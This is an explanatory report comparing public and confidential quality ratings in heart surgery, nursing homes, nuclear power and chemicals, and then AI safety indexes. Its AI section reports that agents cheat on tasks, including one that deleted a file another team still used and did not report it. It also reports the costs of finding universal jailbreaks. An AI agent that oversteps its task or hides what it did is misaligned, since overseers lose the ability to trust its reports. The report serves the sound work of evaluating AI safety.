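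The report cards also led to more operations. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients benefited slightly. Sicker patients got no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack.

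It is less certain that more of the sicker patients died. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points assuming the report cards began to have an effect in New York in 1993, when doctors had seen surgeons' names in them, but it did not change significantly assuming the effect began in 1991.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, they found, as earlier researchers had, that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people. Both findings come from the same Medicare records, and they differ because only one includes the patients surgeons turned down.

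The study did find one clear benefit, in that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

That conclusion has limits. The study covers at most four years of publication, which is too short for bad surgeons to leave and others to improve their skills. Patients' hospital spending in the previous year is a crude measure of illness. Only New York and Pennsylvania had report cards, so anything else that changed the treatment of their heart patients in those years could look like an effect of publication. The main findings about sicker patients still held when the two states were compared with just three neighbouring states, and when they were allowed their own long-term trend.

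### Removing the reason to refuse

Since 2006, New York has left patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low, out of its public reports. These patients are extremely likely to die, but surgery may be their best hope. The health department says it excluded them so that doctors could accept such cases without worrying about their published results. From 2013 to 2015, the exclusion covered 610 patients, or 1% of all heart operations.

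An exclusion like this protects the sickest patients from being refused, but nobody outside the hospital can then see how well it treats them. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital scored on all its heart attack patients gains nothing by refusing to operate on one of them, because that patient still counts toward its score.

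### What made hospitals improve?

Few patients left bad hospitals after report cards were published. This meant the reports didn't work as crash-test stars are meant to, by making producers improve to win back customers. Chassin and colleagues found that hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7% of New York's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. In Pennsylvania, a 1998 survey by Schneider and Epstein found that only 12% of bypass patients knew about the state's report before their surgery. Fewer than 1% both knew their hospital's or surgeon's rating and said it had influenced their choice. Referring doctors knew about the reports but mostly ignored them. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 87% of Pennsylvania's cardiologists said the report had little or no influence on where they sent patients.

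Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, did find that the report cards had some effect on patient numbers, using monthly data on New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as significantly worse than average, it lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of a typical hospital's volume. After that, the loss was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hospitals identified as significantly better than average gained no detectable number of patients.

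Only the lower-risk patients left. Cutler and colleagues think patients or their doctors were probably choosing to go elsewhere, since a hospital refusing difficult cases would have lost its high-risk patients instead. This conflicts less with the study by Dranove and colleagues than it seems to, because a comparison between New York hospitals wouldn't show a change if surgeons all over New York had become equally cautious.

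The risk-adjusted death rate at hospitals with bad marks had averaged 3.8% before the state identified them, and it fell by about 1.2 percentage points in the following year. Some of that drop would have happened without any report, because the state identifies hospitals after unusually bad results. Such results are often partly bad luck, which rarely repeats, as in GRA's dice example.

But luck can't explain every case. *Managed competition* describes a hospital where 11 of 42 patients died after emergency bypass surgery in 1992. Staff found that they hadn't spent enough time stabilising patients before operating, and that they used some treatments, such as a balloon pump that supports the heart, less often than other hospitals. They changed their methods, and in 1993 all 54 emergency patients survived. The hospital was doing more of these operations than before, so it evidently hadn't improved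 its results just by turning emergency patients away.

Chassin said the figures would not have brought about these changes without help in analysing and reorganising the hospital's treatment. New York's committee of specialists reviews each hospital's results, visits some that are struggling and recommends outside consultants. Some surgeons who did few operations and had high death rates also stopped doing heart surgery in the state. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of publishing the numbers from that of collecting and acting on them. The next section looks at hospitals that improved without publishing anything.

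Jonathan Kolstad tried to separate surgeons' motives in a 2013 paper on Pennsylvania, *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*. A surgeon might improve after a bad report to keep patients and income, or because it is unpleasant to learn that colleagues get better results. Kolstad estimated how much business surgeons stood to gain or lose when patients saw their scores, and compared this with how much surgeons learned from the scores about their standing among their peers. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to profit.

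This helps explain how hospitals could improve while so few patients read the reports. But Pennsylvania's surgeons learned their scores from a document that their colleagues, employers and neighbours could also read, so private feedback might not have worked as well. Some of what Kolstad measured could be concern about reputation rather than professional pride.

Hospitals act as if the public pays attention to report cards. Northwell, a New York hospital group, advertises its marks in the state's reports, including a 0.58% death rate at Lenox Hill Hospital for one kind of heart-valve replacement, compared with 2.22% statewide. Very bad news can also keep patients away longer than a flag in a table does. The Hospitalist describes how UMass Memorial, a Massachusetts hospital, suspended heart surgery for six weeks and replaced its surgeons. Its death rate fell substantially over the next 18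 months, but patient numbers did not return to their earlier level, and the hospital reported losing $22 million in revenue in a single year.

Reviews of public reporting across medicine are only mildly encouraging. In 2016 Campanella and colleagues combined ten studies and found that the risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting. A 2018 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, had stricter requirements for study design, and only 12 studies qualified. The reviewers concluded that public reporting may make little or no difference to which hospitals or doctors people use, and may slightly improve some patient outcomes. They had low confidence in both findings and thought the evidence was too weak to guide policy.

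### Nursing homes that reported their own results

New York counts deaths from official records, so a hospital can't easily hide one. The star ratings of American nursing homes relied much more on the homes' honesty. The federal agency that runs Medicare introduced the stars in December 2008. Government inspectors supplied one of the three parts of the score, and the homes supplied the other two, which covered staffing and how residents were doing, such as how many had bedsores.

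The agency began with a home's inspection stars. It added a star for a high staffing score and another for the top score on residents' health, and took stars away for the lowest scores. A home with three inspection stars could therefore reach five using figures it reported itself. Inspection ratings couldn't inflate, because the agency gave five stars only to the best 10% of homes in each state. The self-reported scores had no such limit and rose year after year.

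In August 2014 The New York Times looked at more than 50 nursing homes that were on a federal watch list because inspectors had found serious problems. Nearly two-thirds of them had four or five stars for staffing and residents' health, which were rated from the homes' own reports. Ratings of AI developers also depend partly on what the companies say about themselves, as a later section discusses.

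The government responded in February 2015 by making the top scores for residents' health harder to earn, which lowered the overall rating of about a third of homes. From July 2016 it required homes to submit payroll records, and in April 2018 it began to base the staffing stars on them. Kaiser Health News found that staffing was lower in the payroll records than under the old method at seven in ten homes, and 12% lower on average. The old method had covered only the two weeks before an inspection, so a home could exaggerate its staffing without lying by bringing in extra people when it expected the inspectors.

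The homes still report much of the information about residents' health. In 2020 Sanghavi and colleagues checked it against hospital bills and found that homes reported fewer than 60% of the falls that put residents in hospital with major injuries. Some homes also exploited the measure of how many residents take antipsychotic drugs, which leaves out people with schizophrenia because they may need the drugs. A home could improve its score by adding that diagnosis to a resident's file. In 2023 the agency began to audit these diagnoses and to lower the ratings of homes that couldn't support them.

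## What happens when results are compared in private?

Deaths after heart bypass surgery fell by about a quarter in northern New England after surgeons there began to compare their results confidentially and visit each other's hospitals. Private reports alone seem to do less. In a Wisconsin study, hospitals with poor results were more likely to improve if the public had seen those results too. America's nuclear operators inspect and grade one another in secret, with penalties for doing badly, and had no major accident in the three decades after they started. Chemical companies tried a programme without outside inspections or penalties, and its members cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

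### Surgeons who visited each other's hospitals

In 1987, heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont began the best-known private comparison of results, prompted by the federal government's publication of hospitals' death rates among Medicare patients. The surgeons kept their own records of every bypass operation. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) gives an insiders' history of the group. After two years and about 3,000 operations, risk-adjusted death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% between hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% between surgeons. The group checked whether some surgeons were treating more complicated blockages, but that didn't explain the gap.

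AHRQ's *Ischemic heart disease PORT examines in-hospital death rates for CABG patients* summarises a 1996 study by O'Connor and colleagues of what happened next. All 23 heart surgeons in the three states took part. They received figures for their own patients, their hospital and the region. They also trained in how to improve care and visited other hospitals to watch everything that happened to a patient before and after surgery.

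The group doesn't publish its results. Its members meet three times a year to review a report that gives results for each hospital but identifies surgeons only by confidential codes. A surgeon can see that his or her results are the worst in the region, but the others can't tell from the report whose they are. Hospitals learn more about each other than airlines in ASIAS do, since each airline sees only an anonymous industry norm.

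After the training and visits, there were 74 fewer deaths than the earlier rates predicted, a fall of 24% (roughly 234 deaths instead of 308). Death rates had shown no consistent trend beforehand, and Iribarne and colleagues note that the drop came within nine months, with no change in how ill the patients were. Such a quick fall is hard to explain by gradual progress in medicine. But every surgeon in the region had joined, so O'Connor and colleagues had no similar group outside the programme for comparison.

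Over the longer term, the region's death rate fell from an average of 3.4% in 1987–99 to 1.8% in 2012–17, even though patients were getting sicker. But the national rate in 2017 was also 1.8%, so the rest of the country had reached the same level. Iribarne and colleagues warn that the group's work coincided with the improvement and may not have caused it. They also can't say which of its early measures helped most.

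### New York, New England and Massachusetts

New York was publishing its report cards in the same years, and neighbouring Massachusetts had no statewide reporting at all. Deaths fell in all three places:

| Region | What it did | Period | Fall in risk-adjusted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Public report cards | 1989–92 | 41% |
| Northern New England | Confidential comparison, training and visits | 1987–93 | 24% |
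| Massachusetts | No statewide reporting | 1990–92 | 35% |

The Massachusetts figure comes from *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*. By 1994 the state's fall in mortality had reached 42%. This table alone would make a reader doubt that either programme had any effect.

The table makes Massachusetts look better than it was, though. Its hospitals lost 4.7% of bypass patients in 1990, while New York's had lost 3.5% the year before, so Massachusetts had more room to improve. In 1994 its unadjusted rate was still 3.3%, higher than New York's in 1992. The periods and risk-adjustment methods also differ, and the Massachusetts study relied on administrative records. Surgeons in Boston may also have learned from their neighbours, which would make both programmes look less effective than they were.

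Medicare data allow a fairer comparison, at least for older patients. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that by 1992 New York, which published its results, had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. According to Iribarne and colleagues, the same research found equally low rates in northern New England, which kept its results confidential.

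A later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, covers 1994 to 1999. The odds of death were 34% lower in New York than in the parts of the country without such programmes, and 21% lower in Pennsylvania. Death rates changed at a similar pace everywhere except in New Jersey, where they fell significantly. Only New Jersey started its programme during those years. This is some evidence that organised programmes help, but the study's conclusion groups public reporting with regional improvement schemes, so it doesn't show which is better.

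These comparisons make it unlikely that hospitals need publicity to reach a low death rate. They can't show how much either arrangement contributed, because they cover only a few regions, which differed in many other ways. New York's health department also visited struggling hospitals, so the state's results can't be credited to publicity alone. All the figures leave out patients who never had surgery, so they can't show whether New England's surgeons, whose scores were confidential, turned away fewer of the sickest patients.

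### The Wisconsin experiment

To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information, researchers would have to give similar hospitals the same kind of results and publish them for only some of the hospitals. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler came close to this in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003).

In the autumn of 2001 an alliance of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in surgery, other care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care. To get people to read it, the employers listed the best hospitals first, highlighted them with a band of colour, put the report in the local newspaper and mailed it to employees' homes. Researchers randomly assigned Wisconsin's other 98 general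 hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or nothing. They dropped seven hospitals because of missing data.

About nine months later they asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve, and in Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, they checked the results after two years. The differences were largest among hospitals with poor maternity scores, many of which had too many patients bleeding heavily after giving birth:

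| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart care improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce bleeding | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

Hospitals that received a private report also knew about their poor maternity scores, but most did nothing to reduce bleeding. Two years later they were doing no better than hospitals that had received no report. As in New York, some low scorers would have improved anyway, but that can't explain why nearly all the publicly named ones improved.

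Losing patients was not what made hospitals improve. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors. But the report did affect hospitals' reputations. Before it came out, 40% of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Just afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could name one, and after two years the figure was still 46%.

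The named hospitals also resented the report. They considered it less accurate than the other groups did, and the worst scorers were the most critical. When the researchers asked the hospitals how their scores would improve by the next report, 62% mentioned better care, while 15% expected to improve only by changing how they coded their records. Those changes could have been corrections of real errors or attempts to game the scores.

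This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it is fragile. The researchers chose the private group at random but not the public one, which consisted of the hospitals near Madison. Those hospitals already dealt with the employers' alliance and may have been unusually responsive to it. The hospitals also reported their own improvement work. The sample was small, and if one more of the eight low-scoring hospitals in the public group had kept its bad rating, the difference between the groups would no longer have been statistically significant.

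A second analysis, which accounted for hospital size, gave a different result. Hospitals with public and private reports improved about equally, and more than hospitals with no report. The gap between public and private returned only when the researchers removed one large hospital, which was bound to make the public group look better because it was the only hospital in that group whose rating had fallen.

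The private report was also a weak version of pooling. Hospitals received it without any training, meetings or visits, and it contained less about how similar hospitals performed than the public group's version. The Wisconsin study is therefore compatible with the New England one. It suggests that a hospital can easily ignore a confidential report that it never has to discuss with anyone.

### How nuclear operators grade each other

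America's nuclear operators made private grades hard to ignore. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history of INPO, describes a "surprising success of self-regulation". The title echoes what the head of Detroit Edison, an electricity company, told his fellow chief executives in a speech: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

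He had good reason to think so. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that countries can make electricity in other ways, so one accident could close every nuclear plant. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power. American operators are also financially responsible for each other. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, calls this a "suicide pact".

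INPO's inspectors include experienced plant operators, who know where problems are likely to be. By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It rates each plant and keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives see how their plants compare. The ratings also affect how much a plant's insurance costs. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

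A chief executive with a bad rating therefore has to face the people whose companies would pay for an accident, and can order the spending to fix the problem, unlike a quality manager in Wisconsin who receives a private report in the post.

The American nuclear industry's record under INPO is good, but it's hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Taylor and Wolak call it a major factor. They found no major accident at an American nuclear plant after Three Mile Island, and the plants' output rose from less than 50% of their maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. But output mainly measures reliability, and it had begun to rise before INPO existed. Serious accidents are also rare. Even if the country averaged one every 30 years, it would have a 37% chance of going 30 years without any. As with the airlines, every operator belongs to the scheme, and a government regulator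 oversees them all.

People who live near a reactor would bear much of the harm from an accident, yet they can't find out how INPO rates the plant. They have to rely on the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which hasn't always examined the same things closely. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how researchers began work in 1982 on a way for the commission to judge how well companies managed their plants. The industry resisted "intrusive" inspections of management, and in the mid-1980s the commission left the matter to self-regulation led by INPO. If INPO had then been too lenient with a badly run company, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

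INPO's defenders can reply that plant staff speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. INPO has also been willing to involve the regulator. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The threat of INPO going to the regulator presumably makes its private advice more persuasive. Even the government panel on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which recommended INPO as a model for oil companies, described self-policing as a supplement to government oversight.

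### A programme without inspections

Chemical companies had a similar reason to worry about each other. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

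The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but it set no minimum for what a company had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

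King and Lenox tested the programme with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each substance by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the expected pollution from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that.

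The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they didn't improve any faster after joining. Some results suggest that they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is safer to say only that the programme produced no visible benefit for its members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the non-members were the ones that sped up, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it.

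The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care was useless. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. Routine emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, and the programme may have made members better prepared for accidents. But a careless company could join, look as responsible as everyone else and change very little.

INPO differed from the original Responsible Care in how companies joined, who checked them and what happened if they did badly:

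| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 electricity companies (in 2011) | 130 to 160 chemical companies |
| Reason to join | Very hard to get insurance otherwise | Required for membership of the trade association |
| Inspection | Expert teams every two years | Companies assessed themselves |
| Results of doing badly | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance and possible referral to the regulator | Offers of help |

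Both organisations admitted companies that weren't yet safe. The important difference was that nuclear operators couldn't easily leave. Nash notes that companies benefit from a trade association's lobbying even if they aren't members, so expulsion wasn't much of a threat to a chemical company. Competition law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members, which is one reason King and Lenox think penalties should come from well-informed outsiders.

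INPO had other advantages that are harder to copy. It had fewer members to watch. They also competed less because government agencies regulated the price of their electricity, which limited the extra profit they could earn by neglecting safety. Taylor and Wolak warn that changes in the electricity market since the 1990s may have strengthened the conflict between safety and profit.

The chemical industry eventually tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and introduced outside checks on a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry first resisted the study's findings, then brought in third-party verification and a system for disciplining members. His later research suggests that members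 became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. The industry made several of these changes around the same time, so it's hard to tell whether the inspections or the penalties helped more.

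## Have public AI safety ratings changed what developers do?

Public ratings have probably persuaded some AI developers to reveal more about their safety work, but there is little evidence that the ratings have made models safer. In the best-known index, the average grade rose in late 2025 but had fallen most of the way back by July 2026. By then, four leading companies had weakened their pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous.

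Most of the ratings are too new to have had much effect. Carmakers needed several years to respond to crash tests, and three of the AI ratings described here appeared in the first three days of December 2026.

### What the ratings score

Some ratings grade companies and others test models. The AI Safety Index grades companies, and it covered nine in July 2026. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count.

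The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averages the six areas. Anthropic's letters in July 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average 2.55. Its published score was 2.66, presumably because the institute averages the exact area scores before rounding them to letters. This was the highest of the nine scores, but it earned only a C+.

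SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It scores how well a framework identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility for decisions. In July 2025 Anthropic had the highest score, 35%, and OpenAI had 33%. SaferAI's ratings overlap with those of the Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade frameworks.

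Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues first published in 2023, gives a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, such as details of its training data, its computing power and how people use the model. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how researchers ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, was $58 across all fields and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1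 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1. The index is a weighted average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, while a model with those figures reversed would score 70. Closed models are tested through their developer's own service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are tested without separate safety filters.

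Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one that measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

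OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst. However, the two models that cheated most were closed. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%.

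Two days later Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, published a ranking of 15 open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. The share of runs in which the model helped ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

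A company's rank depends on what the rating tests. Google DeepMind came third of nine in the AI Safety Index, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break. Google's newest models were still among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

### Four editions of grades

The AI Safety Index has the longest record of grades for the leading companies. UNU, the United Nations University, reported the first edition's results, and the Future of Life Institute has published three more editions since. Five of the companies it has rated every time are shown here, with scores where the reports give them:

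| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

Every company except xAI ended with a higher grade than it started with. But most of the improvement came between the first two editions, when the institute also revised its indicators, so some of it may be due to the change in marking. The panel changed too, from six experts in July 2025 to eight in December and seven the following July. Small changes therefore mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, which took it across a grade boundary.

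The seven companies that appeared in all of the last three editions scored an average of 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai (previously listed as Zhipu AI), account for about two thirds of the initial rise. In December 2025 the reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The reviewers may simply have learned more about Chinese rules, since both companies' scores fell again in the next edition.

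xAI's fall is harder to put down to marking. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and criticised reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence in its favour.

### Did companies do what the index asked?

Each edition lists improvements that the institute wants from each company. Comparing the requests that the Future of Life Institute made in July 2025 with its findings a year later gives a more direct test than the grades do:

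| Request in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic had. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. xAI had published nothing |
| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | It had published a fuller one, but nothing in it tied danger thresholds to decisions about release |
| Zhipu AI and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | Neither had |
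| Meta: do more risk assessment | It had run more evaluations, and its grade in this area rose from D to D+ |
| All companies: publish a concrete plan for controlling the advanced AI they hope to build | None had a plan the reviewers found credible |

Companies mostly did the easier things. Publishing an existing policy takes little work, but a plan to control very advanced AI would require research that nobody has finished.

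The survey is the clearest case of companies responding to the index itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering it in time for the December 2025 edition. That edition advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to answer too, but only Meta did so for the next one. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part shows the companies care. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the number of companies answering didn't grow between the two editions, with five of eight in December and five of nine in July.

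Answering the index's survey also improves a company's score, since participation is one of the indicators. Outsiders still benefit because they can read the answers. But a company may answer the survey without changing how it tests or releases its models.

Stanford's index provides stronger evidence that ratings can get developers to disclose information. For the second edition, in May 2024, Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to submit reports on their own models. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100, and much of the increase came from facts the developers hadn't published before. On average, each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. The request evidently caused these disclosures, because developers made them as part of the rating.

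The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. The average in the December 2025 edition was only about 40. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but they concluded that transparency had got worse.

News reports may put more pressure on companies than grades do. OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute says it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted what people could say about the company. By the time Anthropic published its own policy, the institute could use its index to hold other companies to the standard OpenAI had set, so the reporting and the rating may have worked together.

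### Ratings or new laws?

Governments were passing laws on the same subjects while the institute was grading companies. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, two weeks after the second edition. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

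The institute itself says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The dates don't show whether a company rewrote its framework to satisfy a regulator or to earn a better grade. The legal explanation is simpler, because a company can be fined for breaking the law but not for getting a D+. After the December 2025 edition, Tegmark, the index's main advocate, blamed the poor results on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025), so he apparently doesn't expect grades alone to be enough.

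A better test of the index's influence is whether developers adopt practices that it rewards but the law doesn't require. Euro NCAP's influence was most visible in equipment that carmakers fitted before they had to, and an influential AI rating should have a similar effect.

There are few signs so far that public ratings have changed what developers do. Human uplift trials, for example, did not become more common after the institute praised Anthropic for running them. These trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, compared with people who don't have the model. In July 2025 the institute said Anthropic was the only company running them for biological risks. In December it noted that Anthropic's latest risk assessment didn't include one. By July 2026 no company, including Anthropic, had run one on the flagship models that the institute examined.

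The reviewers found that almost no company arranges independent checks of its safety evaluations either, even though these checks count towards the grade. The ratings may have had some effect on whether companies publish their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic published its policy, although California's law requires a company only to set up a reporting channel and tell its staff about it, not to make the policy public.

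### Have weak models improved since the ratings?

The new model ratings do not yet show whether developers respond to a poor result. Showing this would require someone to publish a poor result, wait for the developer's next model and run the same test again. FAR.AI's launch results contain one test of each of the four models, and Gray Swan published scores for old and new models at the same time.

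Gray Swan's scores do show large differences between a company's older and newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 models were between 8.0% and 19.5%. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, but both differences are too large to be noise alone. (A Flash model is a smaller, cheaper kind of model, so the Google comparison is less fair.)

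Gray Swan's public ranking can't have caused these improvements, because the newer models came out before the ranking did. Developers have their own reasons to stop agents from cheating, since an agent that fakes its work is of little use. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, so some companies may have learned about their models' weaknesses without publicity.

The AI Safety Index allows a rougher before-and-after comparison. In December 2025 the institute told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to do much better on standard safety benchmarks. Seven months later, Z.ai's grade for "current harms", the area that includes those benchmarks, had risen from D to C-, and Alibaba's from D+ to C-. DeepSeek's had fallen from D+ to D-. The institute had also added two indicators to that area, on safety incidents and military use, so the earlier and later grades aren't fully comparable.

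xAI had the weakest model in FAR.AI's test in July and the second-weakest in Gray Swan's test of cheating in December. The two tests measure different behaviour, and a company could fix its safeguards without making its agents more honest. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a bad mark led xAI to improve across the board. The newest grades have also prompted at least one company to dispute the marking. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. Carmakers made similar complaints about early crash tests before they redesigned their cars, so this reaction doesn't rule out a later improvement.

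### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has argued for years that competition can make AI safer. It lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values on its website, and says it wants developers to have to compete to build the safest systems. When it introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it hoped that other leading developers would adopt similar rules. The policy barred Anthropic from moving on to more dangerous models until it had the safeguards for them. If every developer followed such a rule, the first to solve its safety problems could move ahead first, so competition would reward safety research.

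Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simpler version in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, attracted researchers. When other companies began investing in it too, the field gained, but Anthropic lost some of its advantage and had to find something else to lead on.

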